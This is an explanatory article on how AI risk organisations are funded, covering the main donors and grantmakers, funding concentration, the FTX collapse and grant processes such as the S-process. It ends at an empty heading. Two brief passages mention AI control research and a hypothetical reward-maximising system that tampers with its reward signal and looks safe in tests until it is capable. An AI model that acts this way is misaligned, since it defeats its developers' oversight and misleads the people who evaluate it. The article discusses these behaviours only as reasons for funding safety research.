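# How AI risk organisations are funded, and whether the funding rewards keeping the alarm going

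## What AI risk organisations are and how donors came to pay for them

Artificial intelligence (AI) risk organisations are groups outside the AI companies whose main work is research, training, policy or advocacy on severe harm from advanced AI. Most of that work concerns the danger that a malicious user, such as a government or terrorist group, could do enormous damage with a very capable system, or that the system itself could pursue a goal its developers never intended and be hard to stop. Most of these organisations are non-profits that sell little and depend on donations. Most of the money comes from a small number of rich people, many of them with ties to the effective altruism movement.

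AI risk organisations do different kinds of work. Redwood Research does technical research, much of it on keeping control of AI systems that may be working against their developers. METR evaluates models, and its best-known measurement is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The Institute for Law & AI does policy research. MATS trains cohorts of about 100 people who want to enter the field. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) does advocacy and also pays online creators to make material about AI safety, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory of the field's funders.

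AI companies pay their own safety teams, whose members can study unreleased models. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, the field's largest grantmaker, wrote in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that those salaries can reach millions of dollars a year. Governments run taxpayer-funded institutes, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. These funding sources overlap, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropic funds all back the British institute's Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million.

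Research on harms that AI systems already cause, such as unfair treatment of minorities, is usually called AI ethics and falls outside this field. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers into safety and ethics by keyword and found that about 83% of co-author links were between people on the same side. About half of the authors with two or more papers had matched keywords from both lists, so the sorting was coarse and the exact figure deserves little weight. Roytburg and Miller also say that effective altruism has heavily influenced the safety side, and the field's funding history supports this.

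### Who pays whom

One or two intermediaries usually stand between the person who gives the money and the people who spend it.

| Role | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Donor | Gives the money away | Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna |
| Grantmaker | Looks for recipients and chooses among them, often on a donor's behalf | Coefficient Giving |
| Adviser to donors | Draws up giving plans for rich people and recommends grants to them | Longview Philanthropy |
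| Pooled fund | Collects from several donors and spends the total as one budget | Shared Horizons, which the Astralis Foundation runs |
| Regrantor | Receives a budget from someone else and gives it out on its own judgement | Individuals who make grants through the Manifund website |
| Recipient | Does the research, training or advocacy | MATS |

The largest source of funding is Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune. The money goes mostly through their foundation, Good Ventures, to recipients that Coefficient Giving has recommended. According to a Forbes India profile of Tuna, almost all of the couple's grants follow Coefficient Giving's recommendations.

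Many organisations have more than one role. BlueDot Impact began in 2022 as a training organisation. In 2025 Coefficient Giving gave it $25.6 million over three years as general support, which BlueDot may spend as it likes. By November 2026 BlueDot had handed out about $9 million in 1,276 grants, by Manifund's count. Coefficient Giving also helped to pay Longview's early running costs. An organisation can therefore list several funders and still depend, through one or two intermediaries, on a single fortune.

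### Effective altruism and the choice of causes

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how money and time can do the most good. In an explainer in The Standard (2026), the news agency AFP traces it to the philosopher Peter Singer. He argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also make sacrifices for people in distant countries, because distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to found GiveWell, which measures what charities achieve. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. The movement's main causes today are global poverty, farmed animals and global catastrophes.

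Effective altruists try to choose a problem before choosing a charity. Coefficient Giving (2025) uses three criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little philanthropic money the problem already attracts, since an extra dollar should achieve more where there is less funding. Tractability is how much additional progress philanthropic money can bring. Lead poisoning did well on all three. It causes around a million deaths a year, yet until 2024 it drew only $10 million to $15 million a year from philanthropists, under 1% of what tuberculosis or malaria received. After the authorities in Bangladesh acted against lead in turmeric, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%.

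AI is an odder case because there were no deaths to count. Karnofsky made the argument for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He estimated at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI", which would bring a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, would arrive within twenty years. He did not think a catastrophic accident was likely, but he argued that the problem was important because of the expected value, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a 1% chance of losing everything counts as much as a certain loss of 1%.

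As for neglect, Karnofsky knew of only a few organisations devoted to the problem and, apart from Elon Musk, no private funder on a similar scale. Coefficient Giving has since said it expects companies to underinvest in reducing the risks, because they benefit from better AI immediately, while the risks are distant, uncertain and fall largely on other people.

Karnofsky's main doubt had long been tractability, since work on a technology decades away might prove useless. He changed his mind partly because he came to see a real possibility that the technology would arrive within twenty years, and partly because researchers could now point to concrete problems. For example, a system that learns by maximising a numerical reward might tamper with the reward signal instead of doing the task if it became capable enough, and it might look safe in tests until then. He also thought early work on such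 problems would help build up a body of people who understood them, even if the research itself produced no useful results.

Donors who accept this reasoning can keep paying while believing that catastrophe will probably not happen, so evidence that the risk is small will sway them only if it shows that the risk is very small or that money cannot reduce it. But each new funder makes the field less neglected, which weakens the case for existing donors to give more. Coefficient Giving has still given more as the field became more crowded, and it justifies this by the other two criteria. Berger wrote that more capable models had made experimental safety work more tractable, and that people who expected fast progress had predicted the recent past better than he had.

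### From a few researchers to a field

In the 2000s only a handful of people worked in the field. The IT entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford University more than £70 million in 2005, and a small part of it let the philosopher Nick Bostrom open the Future of Humanity Institute, with enough money to employ a few people for three years. Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the institute at first worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement and turned towards AI in the 2010s. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was one of the major donors to its American counterpart, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both institutes were still tiny in 2015, when Coefficient Giving's survey of the field, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put each at roughly $1 million a year.

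The first large gift came in January 2015, when Musk gave FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. About 300 applicants asked for a total of about $100 million, and 37 projects won grants. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 so that FLI could fund all the proposals its review panel thought strongest. FLI passed on £1 million of the money from Musk and Open Philanthropy to Bostrom's institute and a similar centre at Cambridge, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

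GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the public account of Open Philanthropy's decision, shows how small the circle of funders and applicants was. One applicant was a friend of several staff members and a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy. The head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which submitted two proposals, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. A review panel decided the awards, which limits what one can infer from these ties. The staff also described a tension in working with the Future of Life Institute (FLI) as a partner while it was raising money from them. They had expected clearly more very strong proposals than they found, based on FLI's estimate of how many first-round proposals were of high quality.

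Open Philanthropy began as a joint project of GiveWell and Good Ventures. In 2016 it made AI a major priority and gave $5.5 million for a new centre at Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell, its largest AI grant until then, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. Karnofsky published his doubts along with his plans. Most existing organisations had links to effective altruism, and he worried that he and his colleagues were in an "echo chamber". He also worried that people he paid to discuss the misuse of AI would have "incentives to attract as much attention as possible" and so cause premature regulation. To test their views, he and his colleagues asked to talk with 35 AI researchers they did not know well, and 25 had agreed by the time he wrote. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, but a few prominent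 researchers who seemed likely to be very sceptical declined to talk, so the sample may have over-represented researchers who shared their views.

Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). That year the Centre for Effective Altruism started the Long-Term Future Fund, which made mostly small grants to individuals and new projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019 with Tallinn's money and by 2023 was organising $33 million a year in grants. Also in 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a side project, run by Stanford-linked students, that later became MATS, whose first cohort had five fellows.

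ChatGPT came out in November 2022. That same month, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and the field lost one of its newest large donors, FTX's founder Sam Bankman-Fried. The field kept growing. Manifund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (which pools several donors' money to fill urgent gaps) and the German foundation behind the GTR AI Safety Fund all date from 2023. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Berger described the earlier pace as a slow start, so part of the increase was catching up.

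Organisations sometimes faced obstacles other than a lack of money. Oxford froze the Future of Humanity Institute's hiring in late 2020 and restricted its fundraising, and the institute closed in April 2024 after years of friction with the Faculty of Philosophy. Ough's account relies largely on former staff, since the university would not answer his detailed questions, and the magazine that published it takes money from Coefficient Giving.

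In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving to show that it now worked for many donors rather than mainly for Moskovitz and Tuna. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre on philanthropy, that she had always intended the organisation's research for other donors as well, which was why she had not simply hired staff at Good Ventures. The organisation turned its programme areas into funds that outsiders could join and invited anyone looking to give more than $250,000 a year to get in touch. Donors other than Good Ventures gave more than $100 million through it in 2024 and more than $200 million in 2025. Little of this seems to have reached AI work. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the outside money had gone mostly to global health, and the two big shared funds that Coefficient Giving presented as its models were for lead poisoning and economic growth.

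Critics make four charges against this funding. They say it rewards alarm, because people paid to study a danger could lose their income if the danger came to seem small. They say it also rewards agreement with the funder, because an organisation with one large backer takes a risk whenever it contradicts that backer. Some critics object that the money depends on the wealth of the AI companies, in which donors such as Moskovitz have invested. Others say it buys political influence for a small, unelected group.

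## How much money there is and how few donors give it

Several of these charges depend on how concentrated the funding is, meaning how far a few sources supply most of it.

Manifund's database Trace lists more than 800 funders of AI safety, but in that total someone who gave a few thousand dollars counts as much as Coefficient Giving. How much each funder gives matters more. In its bulletin of 1 November 2026, Manifund estimated what thirteen grantmakers gave to AI safety in 2025 and what they would give in 2026. The percentages below are shares of each year's total.

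| Grantmaker | 2025, $ million | Expected 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 (72.2%) | 1,000 (54.0%) |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 (13.5%) |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 (10.6%) | 200 (10.8%) |
| Macroscopic | 30 (5.3%) | 100 (5.4%) |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 (5.4%) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 (6.2%) | 64 (3.5%) |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 (2.4%) |
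| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 (2.6%) | 40 (2.2%) |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 (1.8%) | 20 (1.1%) |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 (0.6%) |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 (0.5%) |
| Manifund | 6 (1.1%) | 8 (0.4%) |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 (0.2%) | 4 (0.2%) |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** |

The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit that also gives to animal welfare. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and his wife Wendy fund Schmidt Sciences. At Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, part-time evaluators advise a group of donors on which grants to make. The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026.

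On these figures the money will more than triple in a year. Coefficient Giving accounts for a little under half of the increase.

### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure is the largest funder's share, which falls from 72% to 54%. It ignores how the rest of the money is divided, so economists often square every funder's share and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here each s is one funder's share of the total, as a fraction. H is also the probability that two dollars picked at random from the total came from the same funder. The effective number of funders, 1/H, is the number of equally large funders that would produce the same H. For example, if five funders give a fifth each, H is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2 and the effective number is 5. If one of them gives 80% and the other four give 5% each, H rises to 0.65 and the effective number drops to about 1.5.

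Eight grantmakers gave money in 2025. Coefficient Giving's squared share of the total was 0.522, Longview's was 0.011, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's was 0.004, and the squared shares of the other five added up to about 0.004. The sum of these, H, was 0.541, so the effective number of funders (1/H) was 1.85. The field was therefore more concentrated than it would have been with two equal funders.

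For 2026, H is 0.330 and the effective number is 3.03. About half of the rise in the effective number comes from one newcomer, the OpenAI Foundation, which is expected to give $250 million. Without that money, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62% and the effective number would be 2.4.

### How reliable the figures are

Manifund warns that some money appears in two rows, such as Coefficient Giving's grant to BlueDot. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $2.77 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund's website, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing, is sending about $2 million through Lightcone Commons. This double counting barely affects how concentrated the funding looks, because removing BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund from the 2026 column raises Coefficient Giving's share by less than one percentage point.

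Uncertainty about Coefficient Giving's own total matters more. Manifund reached $409 million for 2025 by adding two public grant lists: $324 million from a fund for AI and $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks. If none of the second fund's money went to AI, the 2025 share would be 67%.

But the public lists also leave out some grants. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a post from September 2026, puts its 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) at $351 million. Its *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a job advertisement from 2026, says its policy team moved more than $140 million in 2025. It isn't clear whether the $351 million includes the policy grants. If it doesn't, Coefficient Giving gave at least $490 million and its share was about 76%. On any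 of these readings, it supplied between two thirds and about three quarters of the listed money in 2025.

It is also unclear whether the $1 billion for 2026 includes biosecurity. The job advertisement gave it as the expected total for AI and biosecurity together. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI policy team, expected about $1 billion for AI from Good Ventures alone, plus more from other donors (*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, 2026). The September post supports his version. It says Coefficient Giving is on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and it counts biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far. Even if that $150 million were part of the $1 billion, Coefficient Giving would still account for half of the listed total.

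Money committed in one year may also be paid out over several. Coefficient Giving recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. If the $1 billion counts such grants in full in the year they are approved, recipients will have less than $1 billion to spend in 2026. Outsiders also can't check most of the sum yet. By mid-October the public lists included about $287 million in grants for 2026, while Coefficient Giving says it committed $352 million in August alone.

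The other grantmakers' forecasts are weaker. The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", its name for work on making society and AI models safer, but by 1 November it had not published a list of recipients. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for all its causes, including animals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34 million for 2025 also includes grants for other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (JuanGarcia, 2025) counts only about $29 million of it as AI grants.

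Funders don't always give what they announce. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once said it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund found that this seemed never to have happened, and the claim is no longer on the fund's website. Most of these errors overstate what other funders give, so Coefficient Giving's true share in 2026 could well be above 54%.

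### One donor behind several grantmakers

So far the calculation has treated each grantmaker as a separate source. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), Jaan Tallinn was the only funder of that year's round. Moskovitz joined him in 2026 and is paying $29.03 million of the main round. Tallinn is paying $34.10 million, almost exactly what the fund recommended to him in 2025. Nearly all of the fund's growth therefore comes from Moskovitz, whose fortune already supports Coefficient Giving.

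Both men also back Lightcone Commons. At its launch, Habryka expected about $5 million from Moskovitz for the first round and $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that others gave another $10 million.

If all of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion comes from Moskovitz and Tuna, as Muehlhauser's post implies, redoing the 2026 calculation by donor lowers the effective number from 3.0 to 2.9. They would account for about $1,034 million, or 56% of the total, including their money in the other two funds. The change is small because Coefficient Giving is so much larger than the funds that Moskovitz has joined.

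For a single recipient the difference can be much larger. A research group might apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund to depend less on Coefficient Giving, and then find that 46% of the money in the round is Moskovitz's. A grant from that round would protect the group less than it hoped if Moskovitz lost his fortune or his interest in AI. It would do more to reduce the group's dependence on the judgement of Coefficient Giving's staff, because other people evaluate applications to the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

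Some grantmakers have more than one donor. Astralis says it pools money from well over a dozen, none of them dominant, and Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund also work with several. Counting each of these grantmakers as one donor makes the field look slightly more concentrated than it is.

### The collapse of FTX

In 2022 the field briefly had a second very large donor, and what happened next is the best test so far of how much it matters that so few donors provide the money. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, launched the Future Fund that February to pay for work on humanity's long-term prospects. It planned to give at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion, according to the *Future Fund* page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site.

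The fund moved quickly, making 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by mid-June. Only about $20 million of that was for AI, in 76 grants, and another $34 million was for effective altruism, which supplied the field with many of its people. The fund also used more than 100 regrantors, who made 60 of the 76 AI grants. Nearly half of all the fund's grants were for less than $50,000, so many recipients were probably individuals or new projects that didn't have enough money to keep going for long.

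The fund's staff resigned on 10 November. They wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants, as Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

Some recipients never received what the fund had promised them. Others had the money but feared they would have to return it, because a bankrupt company's administrators can sometimes reclaim payments it made before it failed. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* described people in both situations. The American Bankruptcy Institute summarised a Reuters report that some recipients were trying to repay their grants before anyone ordered them to. Some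 also had ethical concerns, since they might be living on money that belonged to FTX's customers.

The obvious replacement for the FTX Future Fund was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It honoured its existing commitments but paused most new ones on AI, biosecurity and effective altruism, expecting the pause to last about a month. It then invited applications from people whose Future Fund money had never arrived, and from people who had been paid but wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors. It considered these applications alongside its others, without promising to replace the lost money, and warned that all applicants would face a higher standard because more organisations now needed its funding.

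Open Philanthropy's available capital had also fallen over the previous year, partly because Meta's share price had dropped. When the other large donor failed, Open Philanthropy was therefore less able to make up the loss. The effective number of funders doesn't reflect this risk, because it is calculated as if funders were independent. In 2026 the same problem could return on a larger scale. Moskovitz has invested in AI companies, the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI stock, and many of the donors grantmakers hope to attract hold Anthropic shares. If AI shares crashed, all of them would have less to give at the same time.

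The FTX case also complicates the claim that organisations can protect their income by warning about AI risk. The Future Fund's recipients lost their funding because of fraud at a cryptocurrency exchange, which had nothing to do with the quality of their work or the evidence on AI. Louder warnings would not have helped them.

### Dependence after FTX

The collapse left many organisations with only one large funder to turn to. In 2024 Benjamin Todd, who had just helped evaluate applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, estimated that more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures. Organisations that could get its money often relied on it for about 80% of their funding. He thought this far too centralised and urged smaller donors to step in.

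Todd also looked at organisations that Good Ventures would not fund, either because of their type of work or because its advisers rated them too low. He guessed that they could reach only about a quarter of the available money and had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times higher in that year's round. These are one well-placed evaluator's impressions and are not based on a survey of accounts, but they show why the field's overall concentration can understate the problem for a single organisation. Coefficient Giving could provide 54% of the total while supplying 80% of one group's budget and nothing to another's.

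There is now much more money, but Todd's concern remains. In a discussion below his 2026 post, Muehlhauser said that some organisations Coefficient Giving rates highly still had budget gaps, partly because they wanted a wider range of funders and money from other sources was scarcer. Coefficient Giving's grants have also become so large that few other funders could replace them. It recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for research on making AI systems do what people intend. That grant is larger than the expected 2026 budget of any other grantmaker in the table except the OpenAI Foundation and Longview.

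### The field beside the AI companies

These grantmakers expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026, which is tiny compared with the wealth that AI companies have created. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe expected about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. That is about 200 times the grantmakers' expected giving for 2026, and it covers only the part of the companies' value that shareholders might give away.

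Berger told Smith that if donors spent a tenth of those assets each year, they would give roughly $40 billion a year to all causes. He added that Coefficient Giving had basically no idea how much of that it would receive. The $40 billion figure is a guess, because share sales can be delayed and donors can change their minds.

If even a small part of the new fortunes reaches AI risk organisations, Moskovitz and Tuna's share of the funding could fall quickly, but the number of people who choose the recipients might change much less. Muehlhauser wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, and that most of this money was held up until a very small number of advisers could find and vet projects. Coefficient Giving already advises dozens of other funders of AI safety. Smith expects it and the OpenAI Foundation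 to be the two main channels for the new fortunes. If so, an organisation could have many more donors and still need the approval of the same few grantmakers.

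## How grants are decided and renewed

Large grantmakers usually find the organisations they fund instead of waiting for applications. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving, Longview and Macroscopic choose most recipients through their own research. Macroscopic accepts proposals by email but doesn't respond to most of them. Astralis takes no unsolicited requests, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work.

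Only six of the thirteen grantmakers in Manifund's bulletin take general applications. Together they expect to give $142 million in 2026, about 8% of the total. That figure understates how much outsiders can apply for, because Coefficient Giving also has open calls for particular kinds of work, such as training programmes and events. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, which invites people to found new AI safety organisations and offers them from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

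One reason for this approach is a shortage of staff. Coefficient Giving has 43 people working on grants in its AI teams, so $1 billion a year comes to about $23 million per person. The 2025 grants on its two public lists averaged about $1.8 million. By contrast, a small funding round called grantmaking.ai, which Manifund hosted in 2026, drew 581 applications and gave $1 million to 33 of them, or about $30,000 each.

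Grantmakers that take applications vary widely in speed.

| Grantmaker | Route | Time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mostly its own search, plus open calls | Within three months for its field-building calls |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round | Application | Just over five months in 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | Application | About two months, as planned |
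| Transformative AI Fund | Application | Six to eight weeks, currently longer |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Proposal of one to three pages | 21 days for a first response, as a target |
| BlueDot Impact, grants up to $20,000 | Application that takes about 15 minutes | Five days on average |

Some grantmakers use both routes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has an Initiative Committee, in which two to five anonymous voters approve or reject grants that nobody applied for.

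Evaluators ask much the same questions whether the funder or the applicant made the first approach. They ask whether the work would help if it succeeded, whether the team can do it, how much money the team could use, whether the project could backfire, and whether another funder would pay for it anyway. In a field this small, an evaluator often knows the applicants or knows someone who does, which saves time but puts outsiders at a disadvantage.

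### General support, project grants and runway

A project grant pays for a specific piece of work, such as a study or a course. General support lets the recipient decide how to spend the money, so it can drop a failing project or respond to a new AI model without asking permission. General support also gives the grantmaker less to check afterwards, because the recipient hasn't promised a particular result.

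General support is common in this field. One example is Coefficient Giving's $25.6 million for BlueDot, about $8.5 million a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund listed "general support" as the purpose of nearly every grant in its 2025 round, though some of that money was for one part of a larger institution, such as $170,000 for a single researcher's lab at Cornell University.

How long the money lasts depends on spending:

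runway in months = money in hand ÷ monthly spending

An organisation that grows will run out of money sooner, even if no donor withdraws. BlueDot's chief executive said in October 2026 that it had grown from 6 to 20 people in six months and would reach about 50 within another year. BlueDot has raised $71 million in total, so it may be able to afford this, but each new salary means it will need more money sooner. A large grant can also leave an organisation with a large sum to replace. If Redwood Research spends its $70 million evenly over two years, it will need about $35 million more to stay the same size in the third.

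### How the S-process divides the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses an unusual method called the S-process, in which "S" stands for simulation. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it together, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. It lets a donor use several people's judgement without requiring them to agree. It works as follows:

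1. The donor picks a group of evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders. In 2025 there were twelve. Six worked on a Main Track, three on a Freedom Track about preventing concentrations of power, and three on a Fairness Track about AI for people with little power.
2. Each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant they assess. The curve gives the value of the next dollar after the applicant has already received a certain amount. It normally slopes down, because an organisation spends its first money on its most useful work.
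3. The evaluators meet, argue about their differences and revise their curves.
4. The donor draws similar curves for the evaluators, which say how much more money to entrust to each one.
5. Software gives each evaluator a simulated budget. The simulated evaluators take turns, each giving a small sum to the applicant for which they think the next dollar is most valuable, counting what it has already received from the others.
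6. The donor can adjust the results before making them final.

Suppose a donor has $1 million to give and entrusts $600,000 to an evaluator called Ada and $400,000 to another called Ben. A research lab, a training course and an advocacy group have applied. The real software moves money in much smaller steps, but this example uses steps of $100,000 because they are easier to follow. The table shows the value each evaluator places on each successive $100,000.

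| Evaluator and applicant | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada: lab | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Ada: course | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Ada: advocacy group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: lab | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben: course | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: advocacy group | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Ada goes first and gives $100,000 to the lab, a grant she values at 10. Ben gives to the advocacy group, which he values at 9. Ada gives to the lab again, at 8, and Ben to the advocacy group again, at 7. Ada then gives to the course, which she values at 7, because she values a third grant to the lab at only 6. Ben gives to the advocacy group a third time, at 5, and Ada gives to the lab a third time.

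On his last turn, Ben values a second payment to the course at 4 and a fourth to the advocacy group at 3, so he chooses the course. Ada has two turns left and gives one payment to the lab and one to the course. The lab ends up with $400,000, and the course and the advocacy group get $300,000 each.

Ada thinks the advocacy group is worthless, yet it gets almost a third of the money. A committee that needed both Ada's and Ben's votes would have given it nothing. If the donor trusted Ben with $600,000 and Ada with $400,000, the advocacy group would get $400,000 and the lab $300,000.

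An applicant can therefore do well by strongly persuading a few evaluators. In 2025 the fund recommended $1,014,000 for the research group Principles of Intelligence. The three Freedom Track evaluators accounted for $1,002,000 of this, and the six Main Track evaluators for $12,000. To give some weight to broad approval, the fund also runs a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated evaluator whose curves are the average of everyone else's. It accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 the fund recommended for the research organisation FAR AI.

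The curves also favour applicants with plans to grow. Suppose the advocacy group convinces Ben that it could use much more money, so that his values for it fall more slowly, from 9 to 8, 7, 6 and 5. With the original budgets, it now gets $400,000 and the course gets $200,000, even though Ben values the group's first $100,000 of work no more than before. A group that is just as good but wants to stay small will get less. This makes sense if the extra work is worth doing, but applicants have an obvious reason to say it is.

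The results depend on evaluators drawing the curves well. In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), an evaluator from that year's round complained that many colleagues lacked experience and misunderstood what their own curves implied. One colleague drew curves that implied no applicant could use more than $1.7 million, then raised the limit for some applicants after the author objected. The fund had told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, which the author found far too little.

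Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the process, replied that evaluators had to skim about 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50. Even if evaluators spent all 30 hours on those 50, they would have 36 minutes for each. The author, who did not think they had read any application in full, still guessed that the grants achieved over half of what a better system could have achieved with the same budget.

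### Speculation Grants and Lightcone Commons

Because the S-process is slow, the fund also makes faster awards called Speculation Grants. About 40 "Speculators", chosen by Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers, each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for these grants. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval. The company running the process says Speculators approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026.

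A Speculation Grant is also the normal way into the main round. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, over 95% of the applications that evaluators assessed in past rounds had received one. An evaluator can admit an application without one, but rarely does. An applicant usually needs to convince a Speculator first and the evaluators months later.

The early money counts towards the final award. If the evaluators later recommend less than a Speculator has already paid out, the recipient doesn't have to return the difference. In 2025 the Secure AI Project received a $520,000 Speculation Grant, and the evaluators then recommended $383,000.

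Habryka's Lightcone Commons keeps the basic method but changes many of the rules around it. Applicants don't need a Speculation Grant to compete on equal terms, and evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise. Donors who want to support the same project share the cost. Chosen "direct grantors" can pay a project immediately and recover the money from whatever the project wins in the next round.

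Lightcone Commons launched with a plan for one funding round every three months and now aims for one every month. Habryka hopes to reach that pace early in 2027, with decisions in two to three weeks. Lightcone Commons has not yet shown that it can work that fast. Applications for the first round closed on 23 August 2026 and recommendations were due around 23 October, but it had published no results by 1 November. The forecasting site Manifold Markets said that day that it would get $275,000, so at least one recipient had been told.

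Evaluators at Lightcone Commons normally earn 2% of the money they direct. If the first round reaches the expected $45 million, fees at the full rate would total $900,000, an average of $60,000 for each of the fifteen evaluators, though some donors pay lower fees or none. The fee rewards evaluators whom donors trust, but it also gives them a financial reason to recommend giving now when an unpaid evaluator might advise waiting.

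### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million in its 2026 main round, but it recommended $63.13 million, in 115 grants to 114 organisations.

The Freedom Track grew most. The fund had planned $2 million to $4 million for it, but its three evaluators accounted for $31.22 million. The Main Track's six evaluators accounted for $13.49 million, the Fairness Track for $8.02 million and the simulated average evaluator for $10.40 million. Donors set the evaluators' budgets only at the end, so neither applicants nor evaluators could have predicted this split.

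Ethan Ashkie, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp, admitted in September that the grant process had also caused "confusion and uncertainty", delays and a backlash from some evaluators. His company had declined to forward some grants that the evaluators recommended, partly because it didn't want to support work that would inflame public debate about AI.

The company asked a panel of nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 disputed proposals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) states that these opinions were not binding. But the company had first told Speculators and evaluators that the panel could approve or veto grants, and Ashkie took responsibility for that mistake.

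The company chose organisations that it had recommended for funding or worked with before, and particularly wanted advice from groups active in the same area as the proposed grants. Such groups know the work well, but they may also compete with the applicant for money, which is a conflict of interest even if it doesn't affect their answers. Four members have agreed to be named, and three of them (the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation) were on the fund's 2025 list of recipients. The company shares individual answers only with its staff and the donors, so an applicant can't find out whether a rival objected.

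A recommendation can also fall through after the announcement. On 3 October the fund withdrew its support for the researcher John Wentworth. The year before, it had recommended $258,000 for research he led. It said it had since learned of public statements by him that it found objectionable and contrary to its values. He had already received a Speculation Grant, but the donors would not pay the rest.

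### Reporting and renewal

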